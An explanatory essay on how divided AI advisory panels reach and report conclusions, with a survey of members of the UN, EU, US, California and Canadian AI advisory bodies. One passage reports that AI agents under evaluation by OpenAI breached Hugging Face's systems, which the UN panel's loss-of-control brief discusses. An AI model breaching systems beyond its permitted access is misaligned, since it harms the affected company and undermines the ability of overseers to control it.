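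A common reply is that people with ties can give evidence without voting. American heart specialists do a version of this when they write treatment guidelines. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016) lists each author's ties alongside the sections that author didn't vote on. The vice chair, Heather Gornik, had an ownership interest in two companies and research ties to two others. She stayed on the committee but didn't vote on six sections.

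Taking away a tied member's vote stops her from casting the deciding one, but not from persuading everyone else. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA has said that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". Non-voting witnesses may also be more partisan than the members they replace, judging by how favourable paid public speakers at FDA meetings are. A panel that writes its report by agreement may never vote, in which case taking away a member's vote would change nothing.

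On an AI panel, the restriction would have to cover the drafting. A company engineer could explain in public how a safety test works and answer questions from people who distrust her employer, then leave before the panel decides what to recommend. The panel might make a technical mistake without her, so it could ask her to check the factual passages and then publish the corrections she sends back.

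## How divided panels reach and report conclusions

Voting is only one way a panel can turn its members' opinions into advice. Suppose an AI panel has nine members, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the chair asks them to vote on whether the chance is at least 5 percent, the motion fails by five votes to four. If she asks whether it is at least 0.5 percent, the motion passes by seven to two. If she averages the estimates, she gets 11.4 percent. And if she asks for wording that everyone can sign, she will probably get something like "uncertain but potentially severe", which would fit almost any set of estimates.

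So the same members can give quite different advice, even if none of them changes their mind. Most panels also discuss the question before reaching a conclusion, and that can change members' estimates.

### What discussion does to opinions

Discussion lets panel members learn from one another, but it also changes people's views for reasons that have little to do with evidence. One such reason is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports an experiment with 63 people from Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions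 within the groups also became less varied, so an outsider could have mistaken their increased agreement for a sign that the evidence was clear.

Sunstein (2000) noted that groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue. At a 2019 event of this kind described by PolicyEd, 523 randomly selected Americans read expert arguments from the left and the right, then talked in moderated groups of 10 to 12. Polarisation is therefore mainly a danger for panels whose members start on the same side. In the 2023 collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics, neither group's median estimate moved much.

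A mixed panel is more at risk from conformity, especially if only one or two members hold the minority view. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated this in Switzerland with 210 subjects, each seated among five actors. Subjects gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's own result. In a randomised comparison, paying subjects for correct answers cut this to 25%. On political questions, such as whether the Swiss federal government should have more power, subjects went along with the actors 38% of the time.

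Most replications reproduce Asch's result, but a few small ones don't. Franzen and Mader cite a Japanese study in which women conformed but the ten men did not, and another in which conformity vanished when the researchers paid individuals for being right, though that condition also had only ten people. An experiment with 90 participants, which may be more relevant to AI, found that payment reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. This makes some sense, because a person who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out alone has good reason to consider what others think. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is very hard, so a conscientious panellist might follow the majority more readily than a careless one.

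Discussion also tends to neglect information that only one member holds. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each person therefore sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, and would vote "guilty", though the evidence as a whole favours acquittal by three to two.

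Panel members could avoid the mistake by telling each other what they know, but groups are surprisingly bad at this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups choose between candidates, one of whom was better overall. When every member had all the information, groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When each member knew only some of his merits, the full picture often failed to emerge in discussion, because people mostly talked about what they all knew already.

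This finding has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such experiments, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different information than when they shared all of it. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of that time on information all members shared. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel that concentrates on an applicant's track record because every member can judge it. An AI panel could similarly spend a morning discussing a famous paper that all fifteen members have read and never hear from the one member who knows why a safety test failed.

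A chair can assign members to argue for particular options. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely, both information that all members already had and information that only some had. But members can hear a new fact without giving it any weight, so a fuller discussion doesn't necessarily produce a better decision.

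### Consensus, votes and private ratings

To reach consensus, somebody drafts a conclusion, members object, and the drafter revises it until nobody objects strongly enough to withhold agreement. This is better than an immediate vote in one way, because the majority has to answer the minority's arguments and may learn something from them. The three people judging the suspect would do better to talk until they agreed than to vote straight away. But consensus also puts the most pressure on the last person who disagrees, and the experiments on conformity suggest that many people will give in. If that person holds out, the easiest solution is to make the sentence vague enough for every member to tolerate, which may tell the government very little.

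A majority vote is quicker and doesn't let one stubborn member block a decision. If the panel publishes the count, as the new vaccine committee did with its 8–3 split over hepatitis B, outsiders can see that members disagreed, but not by how much. On the nine-member panel, the member who says 10% and the member who says 40% would cast the same vote on whether the probability exceeds 5%. The person who words the question may also decide the result, and a majority that knows it will win has little reason to listen to the minority.

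Private ratings protect members from some of this pressure. Members rate once before they meet and again after the discussion, as in the RAND/UCLA procedure. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) reports on a Dutch panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons who rated 1,126 types of case this way. Agreement rose between the two rounds, and although most of the panel's ratings stayed the same, a significant number moved from equivocal to definite.

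It is hard to know whether those more definite ratings were better. The doctors may have learned from each other, or they may have moved towards the views of the most confident people in the room and kept those views when they filled in their private forms. In a small experiment that Franzen and Mader review, 38% of participants changed their opinion after a face-to-face discussion of a local political issue, compared with 8% of those who only received written information against it. People in the meeting may have heard better arguments, though social pressure seems at least as likely an explanation.

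Private ratings also leave the organiser with a pile of numbers. She still has to decide what to do with them.

### Three averages of the same estimates

The median is the middle estimate once they are in order. For the nine-member panel, that is the fifth, or 1%.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of members:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) / 9 = 102.7% / 9 ≈ 11.4%

The geometric mean of the odds takes a few more steps. Each probability p first becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. The organiser multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

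G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₉)^(1/9) ≈ 0.0252

P = G / (1 + G) ≈ 2.5%

Suppose one of the members who said 0.1% leaves and the official replaces him with someone who says 10%. The table shows how this and two other changes to the original panel affect each average.

| | Median | Mean | From the geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 1% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| A 10% member replaces one 0.1% member | 10% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
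| One 0.1% member says 0.001% instead | 1% | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| The 40% member says 90% instead | 1% | 17.0% | 3.3% |

Replacing one of the nine members raised the median tenfold, from 1% to 10%, because nobody's estimate lies between those two values. The official may not have intended this, but a minister who read only the median would think the panel had become far more alarmed.

There is a reasonable argument for each average. If the official thinks that exactly one member is right and has no idea which, she should use the mean. The median is useful if she suspects exaggeration, since the member who says 40% can't raise it by saying 90%. The geometric mean of the odds responds consistently to new evidence. If a test result makes every member double their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the odds implied by the mean. However, it is very sensitive to differences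 between tiny probabilities, such as 0.01% and 0.0001%. A single estimate of exactly 0%, like the one attributed to Yann LeCun, would reduce the panel's figure to zero whatever the other eight members thought.

Publishing all nine estimates avoids having to choose. A reader would see that five members said 1% or less and four said 10% or more, and after the replacement those numbers would be four and five. Either way, the reader can see that the panel is split and that no single number describes it. Officials can prepare for the higher estimates or calculate the median if they prefer it. The full list also makes it more obvious when the headline figure changes because the membership changed.

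Nine people chosen by a government aren't a representative sample of the field, so "four out of nine" doesn't show what share of experts are worried. Panel members' estimates are also comparable only if they use the same definition of catastrophe and the same date.

### Weighting members by their record

The averages above count every member equally, which seems wasteful if some are much better forecasters than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known way of weighting experts by performance:

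1. The organiser writes "seed" questions on the panel's subject, to which she knows the answers and the members don't.
2. For each question, members give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
3. The organiser scores members on calibration, which is whether the true answers fall inside and outside their ranges about as often as they should, and on how informative (roughly, how narrow) the ranges are.
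4. She multiplies the two scores to get each member's weight. Members whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight at all.
5. She uses the weights to average the members' answers to the questions the panel actually cares about.

Researchers can test the method by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and checking the combined answers on the rest. Cooke and his colleagues have generally found that performance weights beat equal weights in such tests. But the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage largely disappeared on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights.

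For AI, it is hard to find seed questions that test the right skill. An organiser could ask how long a software task the next model will complete and have the answer within months. But the experts who underestimated AI's abilities in recent surveys weren't necessarily wrong about its dangers, and nobody can check the answer to a seed question about human extinction. If three of the nine members shared all the weight equally, the panel's estimate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, depending on which three. The choice of seed questions would then matter almost as much as the choice of members. The method is much better suited to questions with a track record, such as how often hiring software will wrongly reject qualified applicants.

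### Signed dissents

A panel can also let the majority write the report and publish, in the same document, a signed statement from each member who disagrees, giving their reasons. A lone dissenter then doesn't have to choose between giving in and blocking the report, and the majority doesn't have to weaken its conclusions to keep her support.

There is little experimental evidence on whether publishing dissents improves advice, but court cases give some idea of how it can help. In the 1989 food safety case, Judge Silberman was outvoted on whether a court could enforce the balance requirement, but he published his reasons, and nearly two decades later the Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the trade committees. A dissent on AI risk could also be useful years later, when people know more about who was right.

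Having to sign a dissent can discourage panel members from disagreeing. A researcher who depends on a company for early access to its models may prefer giving an anonymous rating to publicly attacking the company's position. David Nutt's dismissal gives government advisers another reason to avoid loud disagreement. A dissent can also create false balance if journalists report "experts divided" when one member out of fifteen has objected. Stating how many members hold each opinion would help prevent this.

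### How the climate panel expresses confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has worked for decades on how to report uncertainty. Its working groups used different scales in the fourth assessment, published in 2007. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common system for the fifth.

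Writers first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Together these two judgments give a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence supports a numerical estimate, they can also state how likely an outcome is, using words with fixed meanings. The table applies those words to the nine-member AI panel.

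| Term | Probability | Members whose estimates fit |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 0 |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 0 |
| Likely | 66–100% | 0 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 1 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 8 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 6 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5 |

A nine-member panel could truthfully report that eight members consider a catastrophe "unlikely". That would sound reassuring, even though one of the eight might put the probability at 0.1% and another at 30%. Terms like this work much better for a change in rainfall than for a disaster for which even a 1% chance matters a great deal.

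When agreement is low and evidence is limited, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise writers to say so and to give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. They advise against using "about as likely as not" to mean that the writers don't know. They also recommend explaining what a finding depends on, and assessing causes and effects separately. An AI panel could separate cause from effect by first reporting how likely it considers rapid progress, and then how dangerous it thinks rapid progress would be.

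Critics of the IPCC often argue that its search for consensus hides tail risks, meaning outcomes that are improbable but very bad. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the panel should pay more attention to what its consensus left out. Their main example was the IPCC's projection that year that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists didn't understand well enough to model. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a coastal planner who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

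The 2010 guidance partly answers this criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues asked writers to describe the tails, with numbers where possible, because a low-probability outcome can have a large or irreversible impact. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that writers each record their own assessment before the discussion starts. However, a group asked to describe the tails may still disagree about them, and they are what members of a divided AI panel disagree about most.

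### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It summarises research but doesn't recommend policies. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors, who wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

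The wording on loss of control has changed with each edition:

- The writers of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious".
- In the 2025 edition, they described three positions on the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it could be so severe.
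- In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they described two. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of its potential severity.

The newest version is tidier but less informative. It groups people who think loss of control is likely with people who give it a 2% chance, and it no longer includes a time frame. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 passage gives the number of contributors who hold each position, so "some" could mean two people or fifty. The number matters because the senior advisers to both editions included Geoffrey Hinton, with his estimate of about 50%, and Arvind Narayanan, who compares AI to electricity.

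The International AI Safety Report also concludes that loss of control is a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". All nine members of the imaginary panel could sign that too. But a minister can't learn from the report how worried its contributors are. The omission is understandable, because the report is a review of research, its contributors never agreed to be polled, and a table of their private estimates would have attracted most of the headlines.

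The writing process also makes it hard to trace a disagreement to particular people. Outside specialists, advisers, government nominees, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts, and the writers incorporate their feedback "where appropriate". The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual. This probably helps people with very different opinions work on the same document, but it also means readers can't tell whose objections changed the text.

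Other passages are more helpful because they explain what the disagreement depends on. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect modest effects and others expect a large fall in wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly everything. They trace this partly to different assumptions about whether AI will become cheaper than people at nearly all tasks and whether new kinds of work will appear. A government can watch for evidence on both questions. They attribute the disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

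They also sometimes give numbers, but these come from outside studies, not from the contributors. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible but don't say how plausible each one is. Scenarios like these include the extremes, as critics wanted the IPCC to do, but a reader could conclude that all four are equally likely.

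The disagreement over whether discrimination or loss of control matters more has largely disappeared from the text. The 2025 edition had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, partly to avoid duplicating a new UN scientific panel. That is a sensible division of labour, but contributors no longer have to weigh the two risks against each other in the same document, or tell governments that they disagree.

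## Who sits on today's AI advisory bodies

The new UN panel has 40 members. Its rules cover their nationality, sex and employers in some detail, but not their views on AI's dangers. Most AI advisory bodies that governments have set up in recent years also lack rules about members' views, so any mix of opinion depends on whoever chose the members.

To tell whether a body has such a mix, we count a member as a specialist in catastrophic or present-day risk if their research or public statements deal largely with that kind of risk. These labels are rough, because some people work on both kinds and most machine learning professors have written little about either.

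### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

*Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), better known as Resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN Secretary-General recommends all 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. He must also consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

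Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution doesn't specify whether disclosures are made public or who decides whether an interest is disqualifying.

An earlier draft, from May 2025, would have given the Secretary-General less control. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a 20-person committee that would have appointed the panel. Governments would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten.

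Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives background on the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and to give the panel some guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel without rules of procedure.

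The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. There were about 65 applicants for each of the 40 seats. The UN could probably have chosen 40 people who dismissed catastrophic risk, or 40 who focused almost entirely on it, and still met every criterion in the resolution.

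### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the members. According to the UN, the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went far beyond what the UN had the authority or expertise to do. She also said that the United States wouldn't cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticized the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, Newsday reported. Changing the membership wouldn't have resolved the complaint about overreach, because that was an objection to having a UN panel at all.

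The complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN published its criteria, but they aren't enough to show why these 40 applicants were chosen over more than 2,500 others. In the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres said the members had come through an "independent review". The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office conducted that review, so it was independent of the candidates but not of the UN.

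Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managerial post at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Members have since promised, as UN experts on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government. That promise would be hard to check, and it doesn't cover a member who already agrees with his government.

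The British delegate voted for the panel and urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

### Who the 40 members are

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. Mexico's delegate praised its "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives.

The panel is less geographically balanced than its members' nationalities suggest. Only two members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, count as American, but eight are at American universities, according to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Those eight include people who count as Iranian, Latvian, Senegalese and Italian. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Nationality may still affect which problems a researcher notices,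 but colleagues in the same American department have probably read many of the same papers on AI risk.

Eight members currently hold posts at technology companies. Four work mainly at large US firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Silvio Savarese at Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft. Oweke doubts the panel can be free of industry influence with those four on it. The other four are Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, and three people who run or helped found smaller firms. Several more members have founded companies but list no current post there, and counting them would raise the total.

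Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is the only obvious specialist in catastrophic risk. Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI safety and responsible AI, and Nickel, who leads alignment research, could also qualify, though both subjects cover a lot besides catastrophe. Specialists in present-day risks are easier to find. Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online. Aleksandra Korolova helped show in 2019 that Facebook's ad delivery could skew who saw job and housing ads by sex and race. Mark Coeckelbergh writes on AI ethics, and the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, is best known for her work on disinformation and press freedom. Most of the remaining members build or apply AI systems, or study how people use them, and assigning them to a camp would be guesswork.

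If seats alone determined what a panel wrote, this one should lean towards present-day risks. Critics of its first report complained of the reverse.

### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Members had met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. The report aims to give a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data without undue optimism or pessimism. This standard applies to the text, not to the panel's membership. The report describes its content as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

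A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, yet readers couldn't see who disagreed about what. They also found no account of how the panel settles such disputes, which the British delegate had asked for in February.

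Tucker and colleagues also objected that no individual member's interests were public, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture.

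Their complaint about priorities is the most relevant to a divided panel. They thought the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treated existing harms and inequalities much more thinly, and that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without an explanation of how the panel had ranked its topics, they argued, readers couldn't tell whether the emphasis reflected a considered judgement or just the panel's membership.

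The text only partly supports this. The executive summary's discussion of risk covers AI-generated images of child abuse, deepfakes, and chatbots linked to users' deaths before it turns to catastrophe. Several of the report's seven areas of findings, such as human rights and child safety, are mostly about present-day risks. The panel emphasized catastrophe more clearly when it presented its work. In the press release for the launch (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said science couldn't guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species", which a label based on her career would not have predicted.

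The UN has answered some of the criticism. The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat, but the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN also says that members must disclose conflicts of interest, which helps to keep the panel impartial. This doesn't address the request to publish the disclosures, which outsiders would need to judge the conflicts for themselves.

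The panel has also begun issuing shorter briefs, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the first brief, published on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen later, and neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring.

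UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a later brief on what countries need to benefit from AI, including systems that work in their own languages. China had urged the panel in February to make capacity-building a "core issue". The panel may well have chosen the topic for its own reasons, and it also plans briefs on child safety and the environment. But separate briefs let a divided panel give each concern its own document without ranking them. Ranking will be harder to avoid in the next annual report, due in May 2027.

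### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have more direct influence over who advises on the International AI Safety Report. The expert panel that advises Bengio, who also chairs this report, consists of nominees from the 30 countries invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. Each government can nominate whomever it likes. Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil chose a university professor, while Australia still had no nominee in July 2025.

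Bengio and the writers still decide what goes into the text. The UK government's principles (2024) call for diverse expertise and say that the report should acknowledge where experts disagree and why. They also allow the report to note dissenting views if the contributors can't reach consensus. This rule about reporting disagreement doesn't require anyone to appoint people who disagree.

Bengio therefore leads or co-leads both of the main international assessments of AI. He is well qualified, and the two projects draw on dozens of other people with different opinions. But a government that reads both assessments may overestimate how independent they are of each other. Rules that balance one panel at a time don't address this overlap in leadership.

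### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the members for their current scientific or technical expertise and must ensure fair representation of men and women and of different countries. In 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places.

The law is much stricter about company ties than the UN's resolution. Every expert must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce would be ineligible. Experts must also publicly declare their interests.

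The stricter rule makes sense because these experts have a role in enforcement. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal alert, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. Somebody who works for a rival developer shouldn't take part in that process. However, the rule also means that the panel has to find other ways to learn what companies know about their unreleased models.

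The AI Act also creates an advisory forum for interest groups, whose membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests and small firms with large ones. Neither the forum nor the scientific panel has to include people who disagree about catastrophic risk. The panel's job involves "systemic risks" from the most capable models, so it will probably attract people who take such risks seriously.

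### American committees under Biden

NAIAC, the president's AI advisory committee, had a fairly wide range of members when it began in 2022. Twelve of the first 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia. Others, such as Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society and the law professor Frank Pasquale, had written about the harm automated systems already do to people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to being a catastrophic-risk specialist, though that label is uncertain because his company both warns of catastrophe and builds the models.

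In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. In an executive order, President Biden had asked for experts from the private sector, academia and government. Thirteen of the 22 members were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Five worked for civil rights, policy or research groups that deal largely with present-day risks.

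Two of the board's executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So the board included people from both camps, but those who had warned most prominently of catastrophe also sold the technology. Critics objected that companies would be advising on their own regulation. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, replied that the members understood that the board's mission wasn't business development. He had also deliberately left out social media companies.

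The law that authorises the department's advisory committees lets the secretary exempt them from FACA, including its balance rule. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration ended the terms of everyone on the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

### Trump's science council and AI task force

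In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can have up to 24. His executive order had called for diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education and innovation. Twelve of the 13 came from business, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The other, the physicist John Martinis, had spent much of his career in universities but also co-founded a quantum computing company.

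None of the 13 members is known mainly for work on either catastrophic or present-day AI risks. One member, the investor Marc Andreessen, argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error. That is a legitimate position, and a balanced panel on AI risk might well include him, but this council doesn't seem to have anyone to argue the other side.

The membership became more important in October 2026, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. A few days earlier, he had said that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the government should respond. After its first official meeting, on 15 October, it agreed to commission a report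 on AI risk from the science council (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

That report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". All three could involve catastrophic risks. Discrimination and job losses aren't on the list, although "accountability" might be broad enough to cover some of these concerns. The White House has asked for advice on several of the subjects that most worry catastrophic-risk specialists, but the council it asked doesn't appear to include any of these specialists.

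David Sacks, a venture capitalist, may be the only outsider on the task force itself. ABC News names only federal officials, including the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, whom it calls the "former AI czar". Sacks held that job as a temporary government employee, and he was also named to co-chair the science council.

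Sacks probably counts as an outsider, so the task force can't rely on FACA's exemption for all-government groups. But in 2005 the D.C. Circuit ruled, in a dispute over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders could take part in an official group without bringing it under FACA if they had no vote or veto over its decisions. So if Sacks only joins the discussion, the task force is probably exempt. If he has a vote, critics could argue that FACA applies, though the government might reply that the group's main job is to coordinate agencies, not to give advice.

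Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. These groups can argue their case, but they won't write the conclusions, and the task force doesn't have to hear them equally.

FACA does cover the science council, so the council's membership is supposed to be fairly balanced for the work it does. A critic could apply Judge Murphy's reasoning about vaccines to ask which members know enough about biosecurity or the control of AI models. The government could answer that the council advises on all of science and technology and can consult specialists. The critic would also need standing to sue, which the tobacco companies failed to establish when they challenged a report that the FDA only had to consider.

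### California's two groups

California has appointed two small groups to advise it on the most capable AI models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. He then asked three people to lead a working group on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

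Critics pointed out that Li had publicly opposed the bill and had recently founded a venture-backed AI company. Newsom said he wanted an empirical, science-based analysis. The working group's final report, in June 2025, was less friendly to the industry than those critics might have expected. It took the possibility of severe harm seriously and recommended more safety disclosure by companies, outside evaluation of their models and legal protection for whistleblowers. Li's opposition to one bill was a poor guide to what she would sign, though the other leaders and the writers may have influenced the report as much as she did.

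On 23 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom named four advisers to help carry out a new executive order. According to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), they will consider placing independent assessors inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for the most capable models. The shutoff requirement resembles part of a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

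None of the four has a main job at an AI company, although Jason Goldman was once a product leader at Google and Twitter. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment, co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks, so she can reasonably count as a catastrophic-risk specialist. Alondra Nelson led the White House work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated systems. Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, works on the governance of new technology. He and Goldman are harder to label.

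Newsom's group of four therefore included both kinds of specialist. But all four praised his order in the announcement, and Nelson wrote that the right question was "not whether to govern AI, but how". A group like this can disagree usefully about which audits would work, but it is unlikely to tell the governor that audits waste money or that a kill switch wouldn't stop a model someone had already copied.

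### Canada's disputed task force

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed 26 people to a 30-day task force on a new national AI strategy. About half came from companies, investors or business groups. The government divided the members among eight themes, most of which dealt with research, adoption, commercial growth, skills or infrastructure. It assigned only three people to safe AI and public trust, and one of them, Joelle Pineau, was the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models.

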